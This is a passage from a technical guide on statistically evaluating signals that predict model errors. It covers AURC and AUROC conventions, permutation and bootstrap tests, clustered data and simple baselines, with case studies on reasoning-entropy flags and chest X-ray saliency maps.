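Some programs compute a point for each threshold instead of each output. *Knowing When Not to Answer* defines AURC this way, with straight lines between the points. Tied outputs then enter together, so the curve begins at the coverage of the most confident group, which is 0.5 in the example with three confidence levels. As written, the definition gives that example an area of 0.081, compared with 0.180 when ties get their expected risk. This would make the signal score as well as ranking B, which orders the errors far better. A constant signal has a single point and therefore an area of zero, the same as a model that never errs. Adding a starting point or dividing by the width of the range reduces the problem, but the division is undefined for a constant signal because its range has zero width.

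#### Truncated ranges

An evaluator may also leave out coverages that nobody would use. This is sensible when the intended use determines the range, but the truncated area measures something different from the full AURC and can favor a different ranking. Over coverages from 0.8 to 1, for example, ranking A does better than ranking B (0.145 against 0.224), although B has the better full AURC. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* computed both a full and a truncated area. For one model and dataset, a yes-or-no flag beat all the simple alternatives only on the truncated area.

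Dividing the sum of the risks by the number of coverages in the range keeps the chance baseline at the base rate. If a program divides by N instead, stopping at 60% coverage lowers the baseline in the running example from 0.20 to 0.12.

### Pooled and per-fold areas

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five folds and train five models, each tested on the fold left out of its training. They can then compute an area for each fold and average the five, or pool all the predictions and compute a single area. The two methods can give quite different results.

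Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, report both. They trained networks to classify 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal, and compared the better of two networks with an ensemble that averages the probabilities from both:

| | Errors | AURC, mean of five folds | AURC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 31 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
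| Ensemble | 25 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

The ensemble reduces AURC by about half in the first column and by 72% in the second. Pooling makes the single network look worse and the ensemble slightly better.

Albzour and Lam explain that they recalibrated the models separately in each fold, which can change the order of predictions pooled across folds. An error that ranks in the middle of its own fold can rank above most of the correct predictions from another fold if the model for its fold assigns higher confidences throughout.

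A single prediction can have a large effect on such small areas. In the pooled list, the single network could accept only 18.3% of cases before its first error, while the ensemble could accept 72.8%. This comparison, one of the study's main ones, depends on where the single network's first error falls. By the weights of AURC, that error also adds about 0.0018 to the network's area, a quarter of the total. Because both percentages come from the pooled list, they are less secure than the finding that the ensemble had a lower AURC in every fold.

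Albzour and Lam base their statistical tests on the per-fold areas. This is the better choice for judging how well a model ranks its own cases, since a clinic would normally use one model with one set of confidences. A pooled area instead measures whether one threshold would work across all five models. The weakness of per-fold areas is that each fold here contains only about six errors. With even fewer, a fold might contain none, and its AP would be undefined.

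The integration range matters much less in this study. Albzour and Lam join the points of the risk-coverage curve with straight lines, integrate from a coverage of 1/n to 1, and divide by the width of that range. Taking the mean of the risks instead would raise the ensemble's per-fold AURC by only about 3%.

### What to report

Another team can reproduce an AP or AURC only if the evaluators state:

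- the number of outputs and errors, and which class counts as positive
- the rule for ties, with the number of distinct scores and the size of the largest tied group
- how the program joins the points of the curve, and any starting point it adds
- for AURC, the range of coverages and the divisor
- whether the score comes from one pooled list or is a mean over folds
- the software, its version and the function used

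Publishing each output's risk score and error label is better still, since readers can then apply any convention they like.

Evaluators can also test their code by giving it a constant signal. AUROC should be 0.5, and both step-wise AP and AURC should equal the base rate. Shuffling the rows of the file should not change any of the three.

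## Testing a result against chance

When there are few errors, the scores of random rankings vary widely, so a signal can beat the chance baseline by luck. In the running example, random rankings have a mean AP of 0.371, but 10 of the 45 possible orders score at least 0.58 and 8 score below 0.20. To judge a signal, evaluators therefore need to know how often a random ranking would score at least as high.

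### The permutation test

A permutation test measures this directly:

1. Compute the measure for the signal's own ranking.
2. Shuffle the risk scores among the outputs, leaving the error labels where they are.
3. Compute the measure again on the shuffled scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and count the shuffles that score at least as well as the signal.

The p-value is the probability that a random ranking would do at least as well as the risk signal, estimated by the share of shuffles that do. By convention, a value of 0.05 or less counts as significant. The test works for any measure. It also allows for ties, since shuffling keeps the same set of scores.

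With two errors among ten outputs, nobody needs to shuffle, because we can list all 45 placements of the errors and count:

| Measure | p-value, ranking A | p-value, ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 7/45 = 0.16 | 14/45 = 0.31 |
| AUROC | 16/45 = 0.36 | 9/45 = 0.20 |
| AURC | 19/45 = 0.42 | 7/45 = 0.16 |

For ranking A on AP, the seven placements are those with one error at place 1 and the other anywhere from place 2 to place 8. No p-value in the table is close to 0.05, so neither signal has been shown to beat chance. The signals may still be useful, because a test on a list this short has little chance of detecting it. As *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) notes, the smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of distinct arrangements, which here is 1/45, or 0.022. On any of the three measures, a signal would pass at 0.05 only if it put the errors at places 1 and 2 or at places 1 and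 3.

Longer lists have too many arrangements to count. Fifty errors among 500 outputs can fall in more than 10^69 ways, so evaluators draw m random shuffles instead. If b of them score at least as well as the signal, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

The added 1 counts the signal's own ranking. If the signal carries no information, its ranking is another random order, equally likely to place anywhere among the m + 1. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that including the signal's ranking makes the test exact when the shuffles are all distinct. Many programs return b/m instead, which *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed is too low. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, using b/m would make a useless signal appear significant 9.5% of the time. b/m can also be zero, even though a random order always has some chance of matching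 the signal's score.

A few hundred shuffles give only a rough p-value. If the true p-value is 0.025, it takes about 15,000 shuffles to have a 95% chance of estimating it to within 10%, according to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014). The paper suggests 10,000 shuffles for routine use.

### The spread of chance scores

For AURC and AUROC, a formula gives the standard deviation under chance without any shuffling. AURC is the sum of the errors' position weights divided by N, and a random ranking in effect draws R of the N weights without replacement. If the weights have variance σ², the sum of the R drawn weights has variance

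R × σ² × (N − R)/(N − 1)

The weights average one, so σ² is the mean of their squares minus 1. An output accepted at step s has the weight 1/s + … + 1/N. When we square the weights and add them up over all outputs, the product 1/k × 1/l appears once for every output accepted by both step k and step l. The number of such outputs is the smaller of k and l, so each pair of steps contributes 1 divided by the larger of the two. Exactly 2l − 1 pairs have l as the larger step, and the total is

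Σ (2l − 1)/l = 2N − H_N

The mean square is therefore 2 − H_N/N, and σ² is 1 − H_N/N. Dividing the variance of the sum by N² gives

variance of AURC = R(N − R)(1 − H_N/N) / (N²(N − 1))

On a long list, the standard deviation is close to √(r(1 − r)/N), which is also the usual standard error of the error rate.

AUROC is the number of correctly ordered pairs divided by R(N − R). Mollan, Trumble and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Power of the Rank-Sum Test for a Continuous Variable*, give the variance of that number, known as the Mann-Whitney statistic, as R(N − R)(N + 1)/12. It follows that

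variance of AUROC = (N + 1) / (12R(N − R))

This assumes no ties, which would make the variance smaller.

The formula for AP is much longer. Lopes and Bontempi (2014), in *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve*, derived the mean and variance of the precision-recall area for a random ranking under several ways of joining the points. Manzhos and colleagues derived the variance of AP over the first k places, and setting k equal to N covers the whole list. The three measures have these means and standard deviations under chance:

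| Errors | Outputs | AP | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.371 ± 0.20 | 0.5 ± 0.24 | 0.20 ± 0.11 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.073 ± 0.036 | 0.5 ± 0.094 | 0.05 ± 0.015 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.110 ± 0.018 | 0.5 ± 0.043 | 0.10 ± 0.013 |

With 50 errors among 500 outputs, an AP of 0.13 is 30% above the base rate of 0.10 but only about one standard deviation above chance. The spread of chance results depends more on the number of errors than on the number of outputs. With ten errors, the standard deviation of AUROC stays above 0.09 no matter how many correct outputs the evaluators add.

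Cutting the list short can widen the spread relative to the mean. With two errors among 50 outputs and a cut-off at 20, the variance that Manzhos and colleagues give corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.125, above the mean of 0.079. In this case, most random rankings score close to zero and a few score very high.

This lopsidedness makes it risky to use the normal distribution to turn a standard deviation for AP into a p-value. In the running example, the normal distribution gives ranking A a p-value of 0.10, but the exact value is 0.16. Lopes and Bontempi propose a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can be lopsided. A beta distribution with the right mean and standard deviation gives 0.13. These approximations are useful for checking a published score when only N and R are known, but evaluators who have the data can shuffle instead.

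### How large is the effect?

A small p-value shows that a signal is better than chance, but the signal may still be too weak to be useful. In the audit of patient records, GPT-5.4's AUROC of 0.601 is more than four standard deviations above 0.5 if it was computed on all 750 cases, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. Yet clinicians would have had to review 39% of the cases.

Reporting the size of an effect requires a confidence interval, usually from a bootstrap. The evaluator draws N outputs from the test set with replacement, recomputes the measure on this resample, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting values form the percentile interval. Each resampled output keeps its own risk score and error label, so the interval shows how much the measure would vary across other test sets of the same size. A permutation test instead shuffles the scores to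 break their link with the errors, which shows what values chance would produce.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, checked how often such intervals contain the true value. They fitted distributions to the outputs of 19 models on 12 image-classification tasks, drew thousands of artificial test sets from each distribution, and computed an interval for every set. Percentile intervals for AUROC were reasonably reliable from about 25 cases, but even with 1,000 cases the typical interval was more than 0.05 wide.

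Intervals for AP averaged over a task's classes were less reliable. The percentile method and a method that corrects for bias and skew both approached their nominal 95% level unusually slowly, probably because a resample can contain the same error twice. A list whose only error is at place 10 has an AP of 0.10. A resample that draws this error twice, with nine correct outputs still above it, scores (1/10 + 2/11)/2 = 0.14, because the first copy counts as an error ranked above the second. Bootstrap values of AP therefore tend to be too high when errors are few. The "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the resampled values around the observed score, did better for AP, although it was the worst of the bootstrap methods in most other settings.

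Resamples can also contain no errors, which leaves AP and AUROC undefined. In the running example, this would happen in 11% of resamples. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which compares confidence signals by AUROC, discards such resamples. This is harmless when they are rare, but if they are common, the test set has too few errors for a bootstrap to be very useful, since resampling two errors can't show where a third would have ranked.

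A formula can replace the bootstrap for computing a confidence interval on recall, the share of errors that a fixed threshold catches. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, recommends the Wilson interval, among others, over the textbook one when samples are small or performance is high. For a recall of 0.88 measured on 30 errors, the textbook interval runs from 0.76 to almost 1.00, and the Wilson interval runs from 0.72 to 0.96.

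All these intervals treat the model's answers as fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* notes that its intervals describe variation between problems within one run of the model, and do not cover how much the results would change in a second run.

### Comparing two signals

Comparing two signals requires a test on the difference between their scores. If one signal beats chance with a p-value of 0.03 and the other has a p-value of 0.10, it doesn't follow that the first is better.

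When both signals rank the same outputs, their scores tend to rise and fall together from one test set to another, because an easily spotted error helps both. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by using the same cases for both signals in each resample and recording the difference, as *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) describes for face and fingerprint matching systems. Suppose that each AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.043. Their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.061 if the two were independent, but only 0.027 if their correlation were 0.8. Two separate intervals can therefore overlap even though the difference is clear. For AUROC over the whole list, a classical formula by DeLong also accounts for this correlation.

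A permutation test can also be paired. The evaluator converts both signals to ranks, swaps each output's two ranks with probability one half, and recomputes the difference in performance between the signals. If the signals are equally good, swapping should have no systematic effect.

#### Tests run on bootstrap replicates

Bootstrap resamples all come from the same test set, so a significance test that treats them as independent observations can make almost any difference significant with enough resamples. Suppose one signal beats another in 60% of resamples, which is weak evidence. A sign test, which checks whether wins outnumber losses by more than chance would explain, gives a p-value of 0.25 for 12 wins in 20 resamples, 0.03 for 60 in 100, and about 0.000005 for 300 in 500, even though the test set hasn't changed.

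Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, describe the same problem in computer simulations, where a researcher can usually reach significance by running the program for another day or week. Traub and colleagues ran Wilcoxon tests across their 500 resamples, so their significant results are weaker evidence of stable rankings than they appear.

An evaluator can validly report the share of bootstrap resamples in which each signal wins, and extra resamples only make that share more precise. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) treats bootstrap rankings and significance tests between algorithms as two separate approaches. A bootstrap can also produce a valid p-value if the evaluator first shifts the resampled differences so that they average zero. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) describes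 this method for comparing search engines. The p-value is the share of shifted differences at least as large as the observed one, and it becomes more stable with more resamples.

### Outputs that belong together

The methods so far assume that outputs are independent, but often they aren't, for instance when a model answers each question five times or writes several claims about the same person. In an extreme case, a model answers 100 questions five times each, and the five answers to a question always share the same score and are either all right or all wrong. If the model gets ten questions wrong, treating the outputs as independent gives 50 errors among 500 outputs and a standard deviation of 0.043 for the AUROC of a random signal. Counting each question once gives ten errors among 100 questions and the correct standard deviation, 0.097. An AUROC of 0.60 is then about one standard deviation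 above chance, rather than 2.3.

*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) reports a comparison with 90 paired results, which include two readings of every trained model. Treating all 90 as independent overstates the effective sample size about tenfold and makes the difference statistically significant. The difference is not significant when the analysis uses the independent units.

When rows are correlated, the bootstrap should resample whole groups. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this, explaining that resampling correlated rows individually understates the variance, just as an ordinary test on them would. In one case, the individual judgements of 670 generated texts from 52 prompts were no longer available, so the paper calculated the interval as if there were 52 observations. The interval is roughly 3.6 times as wide as it would be if the 670 texts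 were treated as independent.

Anglin compared two ways to resample data in which the same person may have written several texts. A cluster bootstrap resamples people and keeps all of their texts, while a hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts within each person. The hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate when each person had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each had written only a few.

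The choice of group also determines what the result applies to. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) compares two ways of setting aside uncertain pulse recordings in a test for an irregular heartbeat. In one analysis, the paired intervals excluded zero in all six comparisons. But the analysis resampled segments of recordings rather than participants, so these intervals do not show how the difference would vary among new people.

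A permutation test can account for the grouping of outputs by task in two ways. Shuffling whole blocks of scores between tasks with the same number of outputs tests whether the signal ranks errors better than chance when each task's scores stay together. Shuffling scores only within each task tests whether the signal separates wrong answers from right ones to the same question. A signal that only gives higher risk scores to harder questions can pass the first test and fail the second.

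### Trying many signals

If a team tests 20 useless, independent signals at the 0.05 level, the probability that at least one looks significant is 64%. On a test set with 50 errors among 500 outputs, the best of the 20 would have an AUROC of about 0.58 on average.

Holm's correction controls this risk. It compares the smallest of 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A permutation test then needs at least 399 shuffles, since fewer cannot produce a p-value as low as 0.0025. The b/m formula is particularly harmful here because it can give p-values of exactly zero, which no correction can remove. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect. A search through thousands of a model's internal features for one that predicts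 errors would have the same problem.

Another approach is to compare the winning signal's real score with the best scores from shuffled data. For each shuffle of the error labels, the evaluator recomputes the measure for all 20 signals and records the highest value. This takes into account similarity between signals, which Holm's correction does not.

In their stance study, Sabbaghan and Caragea compared B-CARE with other signals 156 times, using a paired bootstrap of AUROC without correcting for multiple comparisons. B-CARE was significantly better in 122 comparisons and significantly worse in 11. If no signal were truly better than another, chance would produce about four significant results in each direction, so B-CARE's overall advantage is real, though any single narrow win could be luck. The losses are probably real too, because all 11 were among the 48 comparisons with four signals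 based on confidence or self-checking, where chance would produce only about one loss.

#### Choosing the direction afterwards

Some signals have no obvious direction. A long answer might be more likely to be wrong because the question was hard, or less likely because its reasoning was careful. If evaluators use the labels to decide which end of the scale means "risky", even a useless signal will tend to have an AUROC above 0.5. With 10 errors among 200 outputs, the average would be about 0.575.

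The test has to include the choice of direction, which means choosing the better direction again after every shuffle. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) makes the general point that the whole procedure, including any training, should be rerun after each shuffle. In the running example, including the choice doubles the p-values for AUROC, from 16/45 to 32/45 for ranking A and from 9/45 to 18/45 for ranking B. Choosing among AP, AUROC and AURC after seeing the results causes a similar problem, because each ranking has a p-value of 7/45 on one of the three measures.

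Fixing the direction and the measure in advance avoids the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* publicly registered its hypotheses before the main runs and specified a direction for most of them. For one type of model, where the expected direction was uncertain, it registered a two-sided analysis, which allows for an effect either way.

### How many errors a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Happ, Bathke and Brunner (2018), in *Optimal Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-Test*, give a general formula for the sample size. If there are no ties and AUROC varies as much for the real signal as it does under chance, the formula reduces to a rule for the number of errors:

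R = (z₁ + z₂)² / (12 × (1 − r) × (AUROC − 0.5)²)

For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84. Suppose that a team wants to detect a signal with an AUROC of 0.65 and expects 10% of outputs to be errors. The calculation is

R = 2.8² / (12 × 0.9 × 0.15²) = 7.84/0.243 ≈ 32.3

The team needs 33 errors, or about 330 outputs at a 10% base rate. At a 2% base rate, it would need 30 errors, or 1,500 outputs. For an AUROC of 0.60 at a 10% base rate, it would need 73 errors. The number of errors needed rises as the AUROC gets closer to 0.5, and halving that distance would quadruple it.

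The shortcut is rough in small samples. Mollan and colleagues compared it with simulation for two groups of six. At an AUROC of 0.7, it estimated the power at 22% when the true power was 18%, and at 0.9, it estimated 67% when the true power was about 75%. They recommend simulating whenever possible. For AP and AURC, a team can do this by drawing many artificial test sets from pilot data, running the permutation test on each, and counting how often the result is significant.

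Telling two good signals apart takes far more errors than telling one of them from chance. In the earlier example, with 50 errors, the difference between two correlated AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.027. Detecting a true difference of 0.03 with 80% power requires a standard deviation of about 0.011, which takes roughly 320 errors.

A rare signal, like rare errors, can leave too little data for a useful test. In one part of *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, a yes-or-no flag meant to mark reliable answers appeared on only about three of the 500. The estimated difference in accuracy between flagged and unflagged answers was 10 percentage points, with an interval from −26 to +78. The paper describes this result as underpowered rather than as evidence that the flag has no effect.

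## Simple signals as baselines

A signal that beats a random ranking carries some information about errors, but simpler signals may already provide that information. A classifier's top probability comes with every prediction, anyone can count the words in an answer, and evaluators usually know which type of task each output belongs to. A new signal that takes more work or compute to obtain is worth having only if it ranks errors better than these simple signals, or improves the ranking when combined with them.

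*U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, uses the number of tokens in an answer as a baseline risk score. It also reports measures that compare only outputs of similar length.

### A claim about the shape of reasoning

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, proposed a signal for language models that reason step by step. After each step, the model completes the solution five times from that point, and the method measures the entropy of the five answers, which is zero if they all agree and rises as they spread out. The signal is a yes-or-no flag for whether the chain of reasoning is monotone, which Zhao defined as the entropy never rising by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

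On 300 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 68.8% of the monotone chains right and 46.8% of the others. The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). Zhao concluded that the shape of the entropy curve predicts errors and the size of the drop does not.

Zhao also tested several cheap alternatives:

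| Signal | Accuracy when accepting 73.7% | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 62.9% | 0.398 |
| Chain length (shorter is safer) | 65.6% | 0.310 |
| Entropy at the final step | 65.2% | 0.313 |
| Total entropy drop | 62.4% | 0.408 |
| Shape flag | 68.8% | 0.311 |

Chain length works as well as the flag by AURC. The flag is clearly ahead only in the accuracy column, which is measured at 73.7% coverage. This coverage favours the flag because 73.7% of the chains are monotone, so it is the only coverage at which the flag keeps all the monotone chains and rejects all the others.

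The table's random row makes the signals look better than they are. The model's error rate was 37.0%, so random rankings would have an average AURC of 0.370. The row's value of 0.398 is about one standard deviation higher, which could easily happen with a single shuffle. The flag's improvement is 0.087 when measured from 0.398, but only 0.059 when measured from 0.370.

A stronger alternative is to sample three complete chains per problem and rank the problems by how well the chains' answers agree. Zhao found that this reached 70.6% accuracy at the same coverage and used about 830 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,500 for the flag. But the majority answer of three chains is right more often than a single chain's answer even before any selection (66.0% against 63.0%). Selection by agreement therefore adds 4.6 points, while selection by the flag adds 5.8 points to the single chain's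 accuracy. Voting gives the better system, although the flag is slightly better at selecting problems at that coverage.

### The reproduction

In September 2026, Theodore Cochran published *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, an independent test of the claim. It covers four open models: the original Qwen model, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and the 500 harder problems of MATH-500, giving eight model-dataset cells and 7,013 usable results. The protocol differed from Zhao's in seven known ways, including a higher sampling temperature for the chains and a different rule for splitting them into steps.

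The finding about shape replicated. On Qwen, monotone chains had higher accuracy than non-monotone ones, by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500, close to the 11.5 and 33.3 points in Zhao's full-scale runs. The gap was also clearly above zero for Mistral and Llama on both benchmarks. The number of times the entropy rose, a graded version of the monotonicity flag, predicted errors in all eight cells.

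The finding about the total drop held only in some settings. The drop's correlation with correctness was −0.018 for Qwen on GSM8K, where Zhao had measured it, but +0.414 for the same model on MATH-500.

These results show that the flag carries information, but not that it improves on a simpler signal. In an analysis outside the registered plan, Cochran ranked the answers by the entropy at the final step alone. This needs only the last five of the roughly 25 short completions that a typical chain required in Zhao's study. Final-step entropy had a higher AUROC than the flag in all eight cells (0.61 to 0.81, compared with 0.50 to 0.67). A yes-or-no flag is at a disadvantage because it leaves many pairs tied. But final-step entropy also outperformed the number of entropy rises, which takes many values, in seven of the eight cells.

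#### The dispute over the integration range

Zhao measured ranking with AURC, but the original paper does not state which coverages the area includes, and Cochran found conflicting evidence. Zhao reports the same AURC, 0.311, for the flag and for the number of rises. The tie would make sense if the area stopped at 73.7% coverage, because both signals rank the same 221 monotone chains first. Over the full curve, the two areas would normally differ, because the number of rises also orders the other 79 chains. But Zhao reports an oracle AURC of 0.068, and an oracle with this error rate would score only about 0.01 if the area stopped at 73.7%. Over the full curve it would score 0.080, which is closer to the reported value but does not match it.

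Cochran therefore computed both areas. Final-step entropy beat the flag in seven cells over the full curve and in six over the truncated one. The flag won for Qwen on GSM8K with both ranges, and for Llama on GSM8K with the truncated range only. The result in the cell most like the original study matches Zhao's with either range.

More seriously, final-step entropy is computed from the same five completions as the correctness label, which records whether the majority answer of the last five completions is right. On 100 MATH-500 problems, Cochran relabelled Qwen's results using the answer in the original chain. The AUROC of final-step entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the flag stayed at 0.541 and the number of rises at 0.660. Final-step entropy still ranked errors best, but its lead of 0.04 over the number of rises could easily be due to chance on 100 problems. Nobody has repeated this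 check on the other cells.

#### Reading the AURC table against chance

The error rate, which is also the chance level of AURC, ranges from 15% to 92% across the eight cells. In this table, the first three signal columns give Cochran's full-curve AURCs. The last two columns give the normalised AURC (0 for the oracle, 1 for a random ranking), calculated from the error rates.

| Model and benchmark | Chance | Total drop | Shape flag | Final-step entropy | Flag, normalised | Final-step entropy, normalised |
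|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.154 | 0.161 | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 0.495 | 0.342 | 0.417 | 0.330 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.534 | 0.530 | 0.483 | 0.474 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 0.915 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.207 | 0.185 | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 0.691 | 0.553 | 0.626 | 0.523 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
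| Distilled, GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.468 | 0.631 | 0.436 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Distilled, MATH-500 | 0.766 | 0.580 | 0.765 | 0.576 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

On Qwen's GSM8K answers, the total drop has an AURC of 0.161, which is one of the lowest in the table but slightly worse than the chance level of 0.154. The flag does better on the same answers, with an AURC of 0.123 and a normalised value of 0.78. Final-step entropy has a better normalised value, 0.39, on the distilled model's GSM8K answers, although its raw AURC is 0.436, because chance there is 0.660. On MATH-500, the flag is useless for the distilled model because only three of the model's 500 chains are monotone.

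The best normalised score in the table may have a simple explanation. The distilled model got only 34% of GSM8K problems right, which Cochran attributes to a 600-token limit that cut off many chains before they reached an answer. Five attempts to finish an incomplete chain are likely to disagree and to be wrong, so final-step entropy may partly reflect which chains were cut off. Whether a chain finished can be checked with no extra compute, so it would be a useful additional baseline for this model.

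### Testing for added value

A signal that ranks errors less well than a baseline can still be useful if it gives high scores to errors that the baseline misses. Researchers can test this directly by combining the baseline signals into one score, combining them with the new signal into another, and comparing how well the two scores rank errors on held-out data.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran this test on saliency maps, which are heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. A radiologist might trust a finding more if the heatmap highlights the chest rather than a corner of the image. The team scored this as the share of the heatmap that falls inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covers.

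They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested them there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The baseline score combined two signals:

- **Margin:** how far the network's output was from its decision threshold.
- **Test-time disagreement:** how much the output changed when the team flipped the X-ray left to right.

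The team fitted the combinations on half of the NIH test patients and applied them unchanged to the other half and to the new hospitals. These are the effects of adding the heatmap score when the networks reported a finding, so that every error is a false alarm (95% intervals in brackets):

| Network | Hospital | Change in AUROC | Change in AURC (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | NIH | +0.0022 (−0.0011 to 0.0052) | −0.0009 (−0.0025 to 0.0009) |
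| DenseNet | Stanford | −0.0087 (−0.0205 to 0.0044) | +0.0022 (−0.0052 to 0.0086) |
| DenseNet | Hanoi | −0.0233 (−0.0315 to −0.0155) | +0.0128 (0.0088 to 0.0168) |
| ViT | NIH | +0.0002 (−0.0023 to 0.0024) | −0.0012 (−0.0023 to 0.0000) |
| ViT | Stanford | +0.0048 (−0.0004 to 0.0104) | −0.0038 (−0.0070 to −0.0008) |
| ViT | Hanoi | +0.0017 (−0.0037 to 0.0068) | −0.0031 (−0.0057 to −0.0005) |

In every row, the interval excludes an AUROC gain above 0.011. The ViT improvements in AURC at the new hospitals are statistically significant but tiny compared with AURCs of 0.35 to 0.52.

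The DenseNet result in Hanoi shows that a signal can beat chance and still make a baseline worse. The heatmap score alone had an AUROC of 0.618 there (interval 0.586 to 0.649), clearly better than a random ranking. Yet adding it to the baseline reduced the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646 and raised the AURC from 0.415 to 0.427, where chance is 0.566. At the NIH, findings with heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for the baseline signals, so the fitted combination assigned higher risk to concentrated heatmaps. In Hanoi, findings with concentrated heatmaps were more likely to be correct. Margin alone had an AUROC of 0.685 there, higher than the baseline with or without the heatmap score.

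When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the combinations with labels from Hanoi, the heatmap score still had no clear benefit for false alarms (+0.0091, interval −0.0080 to 0.0240). The score was almost uncorrelated with the margin, so overlap with the baseline does not explain this result. Local refitting did help detect findings the networks had missed, raising AUROC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the comparisons at the new hospitals. That analysis was exploratory, and a hospital would need its own labelled cases to benefit.

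Some signals work better together. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* combined semantic entropy and similar signals with a probe that predicts correctness. On trivia questions, many of Qwen3 4B's answers, including wrong ones, had a semantic entropy of zero, so entropy could not rank them against each other. The probe gave those answers different scores. Averaged over four models, the combination usually had a better AUROC and E-AURC than entropy alone, though less consistently on the hardest medical questions. The results may be slightly optimistic because the combination was fitted to the probe's scores on the probe's own training examples.

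### Pooling different types of task

Part of the heatmap score's success in Hanoi came from pooling different medical findings. The median AUROC for individual findings was 0.53, compared with 0.618 for all findings together. A signal can beat chance on a mixed set just by giving higher scores to the types of output that are wrong more often.

In a small example from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It fails once on the easy task and nine times on the hard one. A predictor ignores what happens during each run and uses the task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, as the run's risk score.

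There are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run. In 81 of them, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the order is right. One pair is in the wrong order, and the other 18 are ties between runs of the same task. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it is exactly 0.5 within each task. AURC has the same problem. It is 0.23, while chance is 0.50.

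An ordinary permutation test gives this predictor a p-value of about 0.0005. Shuffling the scores only within each task leaves its AUROC at 0.90 every time, so the p-value becomes 1.

Shuffling within types also provides a better baseline for signals that vary within a task. Suppose a second signal also ranks every run of the hard task above every run of the easy one, and puts 12 of the 18 within-task pairs in the right order. Its AUROC is 0.93. The baseline for comparison is 0.90, the average AUROC of the within-task shuffles, and 28% of those shuffles would score at least 0.93.

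Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the general relationship as

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

where λ is the share of error-and-correct pairs in which both answers are to the same question. It is 0.18 in the example but tiny in most benchmarks. In the agent data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, fewer than 0.07% of pairs came from the same model and task. If a test set has only one answer per question, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC cannot show whether a signal separates good attempts from bad ones.

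Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe that uses a model's internal state after only four tokens to predict whether its answer will be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across questions but 0.496, about chance, within questions. Bulut also ran a preregistered test against a baseline that used only the model's identity and the question's difficulty rating, topic and text statistics. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The test had only 17 problems, and the interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so a moderate benefit could not be ruled out.

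A question's difficulty can serve as a baseline risk signal, but estimating it from the success rate of the other attempts biases the ranking. When five of ten attempts are right, a right attempt has four successes among the other nine, while a wrong attempt has five. The right attempt therefore looks slightly riskier, so within a question this baseline ranks every pair of one right and one wrong attempt backwards.

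#### When knowing the task is enough

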